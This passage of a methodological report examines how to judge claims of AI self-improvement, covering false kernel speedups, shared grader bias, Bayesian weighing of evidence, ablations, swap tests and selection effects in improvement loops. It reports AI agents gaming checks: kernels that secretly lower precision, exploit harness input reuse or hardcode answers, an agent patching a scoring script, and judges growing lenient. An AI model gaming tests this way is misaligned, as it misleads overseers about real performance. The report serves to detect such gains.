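| Sakana's report | 1.13× | 63 |
| Re-test of the released kernels | 0.82× | 22 |
| Rebuilt system | 1.10× | 49 |

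The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Sakana used an evaluation script that it did not publish. Still, the typical released kernel was slower than PyTorch, while the same method, run with a reliable check, beat PyTorch on about half the tasks. These results largely refute the claim that the released kernels were faster, but they support the claim that the method can find faster kernels, though with a smaller gain.

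A speedup can be misleading even when the kernel is correct and the timer works. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from that September, reports results for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times once they excluded flawed tasks. One flawed task ended by converting a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the answer was always 1, and a kernel with that answer built in ran about 124 times faster than PyTorch. In another, the PyTorch code multiplied by a diagonal matrix in a needlessly slow way, and a kernel ran 51 times faster. The February report had highlighted a speedup of at least 50 times on diagonal matrices. Lange and colleagues also excluded the lower triangular task, with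 its claimed 147-fold speedup, because its PyTorch version was inefficient.

False gains remain common. *SOL-ExecBench* rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, most often because an agent had secretly calculated at lower precision. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times in some early runs, caused by the way the test harness reused inputs. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which a kernel works on the matrix sizes in the benchmark but gives wrong answers on other sizes it is supposed to handle. A team that claims a kernel works for any size should therefore test it on sizes outside the benchmark.

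### Second graders with the same bias

Having a second grader check a suspicious gain helps only if that grader makes different mistakes from the first. Chen and colleagues show why with simple algebra in their audit of 114 studies of improvement loops.

Let *u* be the true quality of a version of the system and *b* the first grader's bias towards it, such as extra points for long answers. The two graders' scores are then

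first score = *u* + *b* + noise

second score = *u* + λ*b* + noise

where λ (lambda) is how much of the bias the second grader shares. It is 0 if the second grader's errors are unrelated to *b*, and 1 if it is the same grader used in the same way. If the noise averages out to zero, subtracting the starting version's score from the final version's gives

expected gain on the second score = true gain + λ × (increase in *b*)

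Suppose a loop makes a system's answers one point better but also much longer, so that *b* rises from 2 points to 12. The first grader will report a gain of 11 points. A second grader with λ = 0.8 will report 9, which will seem to confirm the result even though the answers improved by only one point. A grader with λ = 0 will report the true gain of one point.

A bias that favours the first and last versions equally cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. But the loop keeps changes that the first grader scores highly, so *b* tends to grow. If each of 20 accepted changes adds half a point of bias, together they produce the 10 points in this example.

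New test tasks don't correct a bias in the grader. If Sakana's evaluation code was reading PyTorch's answer from memory, an empty kernel would have passed on new inputs as easily as on the original ones. A judge from another AI company may not help either. Chen and colleagues note that in the self-play study where a model's own judge grew more lenient while accuracy did not change, judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

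*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, inspect 453 kernels that appeared to beat PyTorch and had passed hidden tests. The audit confirmed six false gains. That is reassuringly few, but both judges read the same code under the same instructions, so they may have missed the same tricks. To measure how much bias two graders share, an investigator needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to that bias, such as a program that checks the claimed property directly, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of examples with known answers.

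### Turning the tests into likelihood ratios

The four tests sort evidence into kinds, but the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) propose using probabilities instead. In an appendix, they rework a study by Fairfield on the taxation of economic elites that originally used the tests.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, then says that

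odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before

We might start out thinking that an idea was twice as likely to have come from a human as from an AI. If we then found evidence that was four times as probable under the AI explanation as under the human one, the AI explanation would become twice as likely as the human one.

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs have shown how the four tests correspond to different pairs of probabilities. The figures below are only illustrations.

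| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | If we find it, the odds | If we don't, the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | rise 1.5-fold | fall 1.5-fold |
| Hoop | 99% | 60% | rise 1.65-fold | fall 40-fold |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | rise 30-fold | fall 1.4-fold |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | rise 99-fold | fall 99-fold |

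The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. Evidence that fits an explanation well still counts against it if it fits a rival better. A company's announcement that its AI found a big speedup is weak evidence, because a company that had fooled itself would announce the same thing. Sakana's correction was also an announcement, but companies very rarely admit such an error when their results are sound. Its likelihood ratio in favour of a false gain is therefore very large, even though announcements are usually the least trusted kind of evidence.

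### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company reports that its AI made an important kernel much faster. Before seeing any evidence, an investigator assigns probabilities to three explanations: 0.2 that the AI had the essential idea, 0.5 that a person had it and the AI only worked out the details, and 0.3 that the gain is false. All numbers in this example are invented. An independent timing then confirms the gain, the idea turns out to be absent from all the logged prompts, and the staff credit the AI.

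| | AI's idea | Human's idea | False gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the timing confirms the gain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| *Updated probability* | *0.28* | *0.70* | *0.02* |
| Chance that the idea is absent from the prompts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *Updated probability* | *0.76* | *0.21* | *0.03* |
| Chance that the staff credit the AI | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
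| *Updated probability* | *0.82* | *0.15* | *0.03* |

At each step, the investigator multiplies the probability of each of the three explanations by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation is true, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. For the timing, the products are 0.19, 0.475 and 0.015, which add up to 0.68. The first explanation's new probability is therefore 0.19 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.28.

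The timing almost rules out a false gain, but it doesn't help decide whether the idea came from the AI or a person, because a real gain would show up either way. The main evidence on that question is that the prompts contain no hint of the idea, which is nine times as probable if the idea came from the AI as if it came from a person. The staff's opinion is only 1.5 times as probable if the idea was the AI's, and it raises the probability of the AI explanation from 76% to 82%.

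The result depends heavily on the 0.1, which is the chance that a person's idea would leave no trace in the logged prompts. A person might build the idea into the starting program or type it into a chat window that nobody logs. If unlogged hints like these are common, the true figure might be 0.4, and the probability of the AI explanation falls to about 56%. The investigator would therefore learn more by checking how complete the logs are than by interviewing another engineer.

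### Objections to the calculation

The probabilities in this example are made up, and even in a real case many would be rough guesses. This is the most common complaint about the method. But an investigator who calls evidence "strong" has already judged how surprising it would be under the rival explanations. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, Bennett (2022) recalls a remark by Humphreys that Bayesian analysis makes such judgments transparent and more reliable. A critic can then dispute a specific number, such as the 0.1 used here.

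The investigator can also try other numbers. Starting with 0.1 for the AI and 0.6 for a person gives a final figure of 66%, and starting with all three explanations equal gives 91%. Reporting that range, along with the 56% that results if unlogged hints are common, would be more honest than reporting 82% alone. Some of the inputs can come from data. *SOL-ExecBench* rejected 14.5% of submissions, which is a reasonable starting point for the probability of a false gain, though the figure should probably be higher for a spectacular speedup. Even supporters of the method would do the arithmetic only for the few pieces of evidence that matter most.

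Pieces of evidence may also not be independent. If the staff credit the AI only because they have looked through the same prompts and found no hint, their opinion adds nothing, and the AI explanation should stay at 76%. Bayes' rule can account for this if the investigator estimates how likely each new piece of evidence is given everything already known, but this is easy to forget in practice. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* found that once an agent cheats in one attempt, its later attempts tend to reuse the same exploit. Twenty kernels from one run that all pass the same check may therefore count as little more than one piece of evidence.

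The political scientist Sherry Zaks objects that rival explanations are often compatible. A person and the AI may each have had half the idea, and then evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Sakana's results were a similar mixture of real and false speedups. Fairfield and Charman answer that investigators should write out the combination as a separate explanation. Suppose we split the 0.5 probability of a human idea into 0.3 for a person alone and 0.2 for a joint idea. If the three pieces of evidence have probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.8 under a joint idea, the result is about 69% for the AI alone, 20% for a joint idea, 8% for a person alone and 3% for a false gain. The AI probably had at least an essential part of the idea, but we are less sure that it needed no help. This method works well when there are only a few combinations, but less well when the question is how much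 credit the person and the AI each deserve, because credit is a matter of degree.

Ingo Rohlfing argued in 2014 that the usual account of the doubly decisive test confuses evidence that a rival explanation doesn't predict with evidence that the rival rules out. Only the second kind can eliminate the rival. If the AI had the idea, we would expect to find no hint of it in the prompts. The false-gain explanation makes no prediction about the prompts, so the example assigns a 0.5 chance to finding no hint if the gain is false. The likelihood ratio against a false gain is then only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, although the same evidence has a ratio of 9 against a human idea. The timing has a ratio of 19 against a false gain but only 1 against a human idea. A test can therefore be close to decisive against one rival and useless against another, so anyone who calls a test decisive should say which rival it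 eliminates.

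## Re-running the process with one part changed

A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing a patient's rash can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. If it clears, and then returns when the patient takes the drug again, the drug is very probably the cause. This test needs only one patient, but the patient changes between trials. The rash might have been fading anyway, traces of the drug may linger, and stopping the drug can't undo permanent damage.

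Software avoids most of these problems. An investigator can restore a saved copy, so nothing carries over from the previous trial, and can run copies with and without the change side by side. But language models choose their words partly at random, so identical copies give different results and each version needs several runs. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) also sensibly rules out counting a comparison as causal if it changes two things at once.

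Four procedures are especially useful for claims of self-improvement.

| Procedure | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Remove an accepted change from the finished system | Did this change contribute to the final score? |
| Repeat the whole loop from the same start | Does the loop tend to find gains, or was one run lucky? |
| Repeat the loop with the improver frozen | Does a run go better if the improver is allowed to change? |
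| Give an earlier and a later improver the same system and budget (a swap test) | Is the later improver better? |

### AIDE² and its two loops

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, is a good case for all four because its developers tried some of them and reported an inconclusive result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops, one inside the other.

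In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm. It edits a program, sees a public score and edits again until it has spent a fixed budget. The budget covers both model calls and running the programs, so no agent can do better simply by spending more. The agent then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score across the tasks.

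The outer loop applies the same procedure to the research agent's own code. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The loop keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the public scores, so using the private data changed what the loop kept.

The main run took eight days and produced 99 proposals. The loop accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The underlying models stayed the same, so the improvement came from the harness.

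The rising grade is weak evidence on its own because the loop used it to choose what to keep. With noisy grades, the loop would accept about four of 99 useless proposals by chance. Srikanth and colleagues so also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run.

| Held-out benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
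| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests, which is good evidence of a better product. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less clear. The two are indistinguishable on FML-Bench and close on MLE-Bench. The final agent won easily on ALE-Bench, but even the stripped-down starting agent scored slightly higher than the human-built one there. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent. Most of the improvement had already appeared by step 47, and the later rewrites clearly added more only on ALE-Bench.

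The agents also cheated less. On a separate set of tasks, they wrote GPU kernels that had to run fast in isolation, and Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a kernel as reward hacking (raising a score without achieving its purpose) if it crashed there or lost more than half its apparent speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The difference between the final agent and the human-built one is about three of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The measure also counts kernels that were written without cheating but work well only in isolation.

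### Removing an accepted change

Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter and which are unused leftovers. One part that might matter is its choice among five strategies for drafting solutions, whereas the starting agent always built on its best solution so far. Another is its use of a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and leaves money for more attempts. Someone could test how much the summaries contribute by restoring the final agent, replacing the summaries with the full history and running it again with the same budget.

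They did test one change without a new run. The final agent has a rule meant to keep it from submitting a solution that scored well by luck. They replayed the rule on saved runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Anyone reading the code might have credited this rule with the fall in cheating. Replay works here because the rule only ranks solutions that already exist. A change to the prompts would alter every later step, so testing it requires a new run.

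The final agent also patched the scoring script for one task, which had marked every test case as failed if a single one crashed. Some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may therefore come from the patch rather than better research. Grading the starting agent with the same patch would show how much. The patch can't explain the gains on the four held-out benchmarks, which have their own scoring.

Testing edits separately can considerably change the explanation of why a system improved. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, had AI coding agents redesign systems that navigate or handle objects in simulated environments. They then added some of the edits the search had kept to the original system, one at a time. In one navigation system, a single edit that made it tolerate small errors in elevation readings and reworded its directions raised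 the success rate by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for all the edits together. In another system, the search had kept an edit that made the system vote among three answers, but adding this edit alone lowered success on held-out tasks by 7 points.

Adding an edit to the original system and removing it from the finished one can give different results. Suppose two edits fix the same fault and either one alone adds 5 points. Removing either one from the finished system doesn't lower the score, because the other still fixes the fault, so each looks useless. Now suppose one edit shows the model longer error messages and the other tells it how to use them. Adding either one alone to the original system may not help, although together they help a lot. If the budget allows, an investigator should run both tests.

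Removing an edit from the finished system doesn't show that the loop needed it, because the loop might find a substitute if it ran again without that edit.

An investigator can remove part of the loop in the same way. *AgentAssemble* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own instructions for assembling 3D objects with moving parts, and normally undoes rewrites that don't help. In a run without this rule, the instructions were no better after nine rounds than at the start. The steady progress in the normal run therefore depended on discarding bad rewrites, since the rewrites were unreliable.

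### Repeating the whole loop

Srikanth and colleagues ran the full AIDE² loop two more times. One run accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four. The loop found apparent improvements every time, though fewer than in the main run. The paper reports held-out scores only for agents from the main run, so the reruns don't show that the held-out gains are repeatable.

A single run can be misleading when success is rare. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a short program that asks a language model to improve code, including the program's own. With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs (12%) improved the program's results by at least 3%. Someone who saw only one of those three would overestimate how well the method works with that model.

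Testing one finished agent many times is no substitute for repeating the loop, because it shows only how reliable that agent is.

### Why one run cannot isolate the improver

Throughout the main AIDE² run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next proposal edited, which Srikanth and colleagues call recursive self-improvement, but none of the rewritten agents took over the rewriting. The run therefore shows what a fixed improver can achieve in eight days, and it provides no evidence about whether the improver itself can get better.

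Even if the rewritten agents had taken over, the run wouldn't have been enough to answer the question. In the two-state example from Chen and colleagues, each improver works on only one of the two systems, so half of the pairings of improver and system are never tested.

| | Gain from system A | Gain from system B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early improver | 0.1 | Not tested |
| Later improver | Not tested | 0.8 |

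In the original example, the improvers are equally good and B is easier to improve than A. But the later improver could instead be better, and might have gained 0.8 from A as well. It could also be worse than the early one, which might have gained 0.9 from B. The run is consistent with all three possibilities.

Choosing two systems with equal scores doesn't help, because A and B already have equal scores in the example. A longer run doesn't help either, because it adds more improver-system pairs without testing any improver on another's system. Repeating the run has the same weakness if each system always comes with its own improver.

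### Freezing the improver

Researchers can learn more by running the loop twice from the same start, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) did this with a coding agent that rewrites itself, and found that the version with the original improver could not keep improving.

*Hyperagents* (2026) repeated the comparison with five runs of each kind. Its agents contain one part that does tasks and another, the improver, that rewrites the code, and both parts can be edited. On predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the typical run with an editable improver reached 71% accuracy, and the typical run with a frozen one scored zero. The zero makes the frozen improver look worse than it was, because the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format and an improver had to correct that first. On designing rewards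 for a simulated robot, where the starting agent already scored a little above zero, the results were 0.372 with an editable improver and 0.213 with a frozen one.

These results show that allowing the improver to change made the runs go better, but they aren't direct evidence that a late improver beats an early one on the same system. The two kinds of run soon produce different systems, and the editable runs may have reached ones that were easier to improve.

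### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing entries of the table. Srikanth and colleagues call theirs an "ignition test" because they expect a loop to accelerate only if it discovers agents that are better at running the loop than the agent that discovered them.

Srikanth and colleagues started six new 50-step runs from the AIDE² version accepted at step 47. That version, the discovered agent, did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-built agent did it in the other three. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent's runs reached roughly their final level after about 20 steps, and the others took about 40, but with three runs of each kind this could easily be chance. Srikanth and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive and don't claim that either agent is the better improver.

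The difference of 0.002 is tiny. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. A rough calculation shows why three runs were too few. If final grades vary between runs with standard deviation *s*, and each improver gets *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

*s* × √(2/*n*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.01. With three runs for each improver, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008, so a difference would have to reach about 0.016 to stand out clearly. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 32 runs for each improver. At 50 steps a run, the two improvers would need 3,200 steps in total, 32 times as many as the main run.

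The two agents may also have had little room to outperform each other. All the averages ended close to the main run's 0.778, which might be near the best that these tasks and budgets allow. In that case, the speed of improvement would be more informative than the end point.

The choice of comparison agent also matters. The discovered agent descends from the stripped-down starting agent, not the human-built one, so it could be a much better improver than its ancestor and still only match an agent that took two years to develop. Testing it against the starting agent would show whether the rewrites had made this line of agents better at improving things. Srikanth and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether the loop should replace its driver with an agent it had produced. The discovered agent could at least do the job with no obvious loss of performance, which the main run could not have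 shown.

Other swap tests have produced clearer results. *Hyperagents* moved improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Its main transfer experiment moved the task-solving part along with the improver, so Chen and colleagues don't count it as a swap test. But *Hyperagents* also reports moving each part separately, with 50 rounds of improvement each time.

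| What moved to the new task | Typical gain after 50 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Neither part | 0 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

The first and third rows provide a real swap test because they share the same starting system and number of rounds. The evolved improver did far better. Part of its advantage may be narrow, because the original agent answered the new task in the wrong format, as it had in paper review. The advantage also shrank over time. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs with the transferred agents ended at 0.64 and runs from scratch at 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

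The MetaRSI test, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9, continued for three more rounds. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports total gains of 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without, and a gap that widened every round. A total gap widens whenever the leading side gains more in a round, so this doesn't establish the compounding that the paper claims. The difference between the two sides' gains in a single round fell from 2.3 points to 0.7. But by then the two sides were working on different systems and both were running out of easy gains, so the drop doesn't prove that the updated improver was losing its advantage.

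It can be hard to tell which part to swap, because an improver may keep what it has learned in its model's weights, in a store of notes or in its prompts and code. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends restoring whichever of these holds the improver's knowledge and keeping the base model, tools and budget the same. If the knowledge is in the notes and both of the improvers being compared can read the latest notes, the test will miss most of the difference between them.

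### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues searched for preprints with "recursive self-improvement" or a similar phrase in the title or abstract, and found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. Of the 90, 60% tested the finished system on tasks not used in selection, but only 22% repeated the whole loop and evaluated at least two of the runs independently. In 73%, the researchers either ran the loop once or didn't say how many times they ran it.

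The 22% may be too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding of the papers, and when a human coded a random sample independently, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. In that sample, the figure for repeated runs was 14%.

Researchers in 26 of the 90 studies claimed to have produced a better improver. Of those studies, 23 included a comparison involving the improver, and the new method did better in 22. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Three more used the same starting point without stating that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. The other nine tested something else, such as the effect of freezing the evaluator.

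The four strict tests gave mixed results. MetaRSI's updated improver won, as did the learned improver in *Sivia* (2026), where two improvers revised the same instructions for a drawing task. The self-improved program in *STOP* beat the original on five new tasks with GPT-4, in one case by 75% to 21%, but self-improvement made results worse with GPT-3.5. In the fourth study, a language model judged the gains, and Chen and colleagues note that scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that checked answers by running code.

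An improver may have gotten better even if researchers didn't report a swap test. The census covers only what they reported, in papers that use a particular phrase. But when researchers in this literature claim a better improver, their evidence probably doesn't isolate that improvement from other changes.

### The rising scores in RSI-Env

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a sequence that looks like recursive self-improvement. They gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, a very simple harness and asked it to get better at using knowledge. The model could edit its harness and train its own weights, and after each accepted update the new version took over the work. The original system scored 82% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It edited its harness, and the score rose to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained on them, and the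 score rose to 88%.

Unlike in the main AIDE² run, the improver changed, since the system that produced the second gain was the product of the first. But the two gains were the same size, and they came from different improvers working on different systems by different methods. The original system might also have gained three points if it had tried training on 48 examples.

Qu and colleagues also had fixed outside models improve the same starting system. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score to 86.6% in about an hour and a quarter, compared with nearly 28 hours for the self-improving system. A fixed improver can therefore produce most of this gain. With another outside model, GPT-6 Astra, the score ended at 82%, where it had started.

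The system that scored 88% also got worse at some other tasks. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, and it solved fewer command-line tasks, although it did better at competition mathematics. The run succeeded if "improvement" means better answers to factual questions, but the results are mixed at best if it means a more capable system overall.

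The result also comes from a single run. On a sample of 500 questions, each three-point rise is about 15 more correct answers. In a separate experiment, the same starting system was told to target SimpleQA and received feedback on its scores, and it ended at 65.6%. The instructions were different, so this was not an exact repeat, but it is a reason to doubt that the loop would reliably reach 88% again.

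A swap test here would require fairly few resources. The original improver and the updated one would each get a copy of the 85% system, with the same time, training resources and research notes. Both need the same notes so that the test isolates the effect of the harness edit. If the updated improver consistently reaches higher scores over several runs, the edit made it a better improver. If both reach 88%, the edit made the system better at answering questions but no better at improving itself.

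### When the training run is too expensive to repeat

Nobody will train a frontier model ten times to find out whether an AI's contribution mattered, but the contribution is often to a part of the process that costs less to repeat.

Google could test whether a later Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements without training Gemini again. It could run the same version of AlphaEvolve with a saved earlier Gemini and with a later one, give both the same kernel and starting heuristic, and compare the results over several runs with equal budgets. OpenAI could run a similar test on the bugs that came up while it was training GPT-5.3-Codex. If it saved the code and logs from just before each fix, it could give them to both GPT-5.2-Codex and an early version of the new model. These tests would show whether the newer model is better at the work, but not how much that work changed the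 finished model.

Some effects also show up quickly. AlphaEvolve's kernel heuristic changes the speed of the calculation but not the mathematics, so Google could test the reported 1% saving without completing another run. It would restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), train briefly with each heuristic, and compare the time per step.

Changes to the training data or the learning method are harder to test, because their effects on the final model may appear only late in training. Developers usually repeat the experiment on smaller models instead. If the gain holds at several sizes, it is more likely to hold at full scale, but the developer should say that this is still an assumption.

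When no useful rerun is possible, Chen and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to the run that happened. Logs from before and after a fix may be good evidence that it shortened that training run, but showing that AI research assistance shortens training runs in general requires evidence from more than one run.

A rerun needs a good record, a checkpoint from just before the change, and a working copy of the improver. The team may not control the improver. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* warned of this in 2023 because its experiments depended on a closed model that the model's owner could withdraw.

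## Selection of runs, scores and published cases

A case of AI self-improvement usually becomes known because someone chose to publicize it. The loop keeps its best-scoring versions, the team writes up the run that went well, and the company announces the project that worked. Luck can look like progress at any of these stages, and correcting for it at one stage does little to correct for it at the others.

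### What a loop of useless proposals would report

Chen and colleagues worked out what a loop would report if none of its proposed changes made any real difference and the scores differed only through noise. This "null loop" scores a starting system and then 99 proposed changes, and accepts a change whenever it beats the best score so far.

The first proposal competes only with the starting system, so the loop accepts it with probability 1/2. The second has to be the highest of three scores, and each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so its chance is 1/3. In general, proposal *i* has a chance of 1/(*i* + 1). The expected number of acceptances is therefore

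1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The loop would record about four improvements even though nothing had improved. The variance of the count is the sum of 1/(*i* + 1) × (1 − 1/(*i* + 1)), or about 3.6, so the standard deviation is about 1.9. A count of two to six acceptances would therefore be unremarkable.

The score rises too, because the loop keeps the highest of 100 noisy scores. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the starting system's score is on average at the mean. With a standard deviation of two points, the apparent gain averages five points.

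| Useless proposals | Expected acceptances | Apparent gain, in standard deviations of noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

A lucky score also makes real improvements harder to detect. If the current version's score is 2.5 standard deviations too high, a proposal that is truly better by one standard deviation has only about a 7% chance of scoring higher.

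The null loop has an expected gain of zero on a held-out test with an unbiased grader. But the test loses some of its protection against false gains if the team also uses it to pick which version to report, as happened in 11 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues audited. Chen and colleagues also cite Athanor, a system that automates research on training methods. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones, as one would expect if the candidates had been picked partly because of lucky scores.

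### AIDE²'s acceptances

AIDE², in which one agent rewrites another's code, accepted seven of 99 proposals in its main run. A null loop would accept 4.2 on average, which is 1.5 standard deviations lower, and would accept at least seven about one time in nine. The two further runs accepted two and four, bringing the total to 13. If all three runs were equally long, three null loops would accept 12.6 on average. These averages should be slightly lower because Srikanth and colleagues did not grade proposals with bugs, but if a quarter of the proposals had bugs, the average per run would fall only to 3.9.

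This doesn't show that AIDE² was merely lucky, because the number of acceptances is a poor guide to whether anything improved. A loop that found one excellent rewrite early would accept few others, since they would all have to beat it.

The timing of the acceptances is weak evidence, because the result depends on the cut-off, and anyone who has seen the results can pick one that makes them look good. In a null loop, most acceptances come early because the record gets harder to beat, and only 1.3 are expected after proposal 25. AIDE² had five, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. After proposal 50, it had two against an expected 0.7, which would happen by chance about one time in seven.

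The size of the gain is also hard to judge from the run itself. For luck alone to explain the 0.075 rise in the grade, the noise in a single grade would need a standard deviation of about 0.03. Grading the starting and final agents several more times would show whether the noise is that large.

The held-out results are much better evidence, because those benchmarks didn't influence what the loop kept. The final agent beat the starting agent by about seven standard errors on ALE-Bench, 3.5 on both MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and 2.6 on WeatherBench 2. Selection among noisy grades can't plausibly explain the gains on the first three, and the weather test is too small to add much evidence.

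The null loop assumes that every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system and that the errors in the scores are independent and equally large. Real loops break these assumptions. Many proposals make the system worse, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky acceptance. Scoring every version on the same tasks makes the errors similar, and if they were identical, the null loop would accept nothing. A loop that requires a minimum margin will also accept less. But a proposer that is given its scores may learn the quirks of the test and build on them, so false gains could accumulate faster than calculated. Chen and colleagues present the result as a reference point, not a limit on what real loops can achieve by luck.

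### Measuring the noise first

A team can replace most of these assumptions with measurements. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent works on aerospace control problems. The system first runs a fixed baseline with several random seeds, and it counts a gain only if the gain exceeds the variation between seeds by a set margin. It then restores each changed setting to its default, one at a time, and measures again.

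Another check is to run the loop with shuffled feedback, or to compute the reported statistic for a system that hasn't changed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) used the second method to test a common measure of "expansion", which is meant to show that training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. A model that had received no training scored 0.280, because a model can fail a problem by chance and solve it on the next try. Only 19% of the 90 studies included a control of this general kind.

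Loops that must reuse the same test many times need stricter rules. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a method that reveals only whether it accepted a change, never the score. Ten yes-or-no decisions can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories, so the method can divide a fixed allowance for error among them. Chen and colleagues report that in live experiments the share of false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7% under existing methods to zero under REUSE. Such strict rules usually make the loop reject some small but real gains too.

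### Showing only the good run

Even a loop with a sound acceptance rule can have good and bad runs. If a team does five runs that differ only by chance and shows the best, that run's score will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above that of a typical run.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a system that learns to detect faked medical images, shows how misleading a single score can be. The configuration with the best result, 87.0, scored only 76.5 and 74.5 when the researchers repeated it. Its average of 79.3 was statistically indistinguishable from that of a control that learned nothing. Another configuration scored 86.5 and 81.5, averaging 84.0. With one run of each, the researchers could easily have picked the wrong configuration, although two runs are weak evidence for the second one too.

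AIDE²'s held-out scores all come from the run with seven acceptances. If the team tested that run because it had gone best, the scores are still fair evidence that that run's final agent improved, but they probably overstate what a typical run achieves.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small system in which an AI agent improves the training of a language model. The investor Garry Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, describes its three main files: one that prepares the data and never changes, one with about 630 lines of training code for the agent to edit, and one with instructions from a person. The agent edits the code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text from a validation set. Karpathy showed one run in which the agent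 kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, and another, on a larger set-up, in which it kept 29 from 276.

The best-known run lasted two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. A null loop would accept about six of 700 useless proposals, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the 20. But the agent ran hundreds of experiments on the same validation text, so the improvement could partly come from fitting that text.

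Karpathy's next step makes this much less likely. He applied the changes to a model twice as deep and measured how long it had to train to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on CORE, a test that combines 22 evaluations. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, according to the *Leaderboard* of records for nanochat, his small language-model project.

A single run at the larger size would have been weak evidence. When Karpathy ran the same command seven times for the previous record, the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell below the GPT-2 mark of 0.2565. With autoresearch's changes, five identical runs averaged 0.2690, even though he had cut the training data by about 8%. If those five varied about as much as the earlier seven, their average is more than five standard errors above the mark. Together, the changes almost certainly made training faster at that size.

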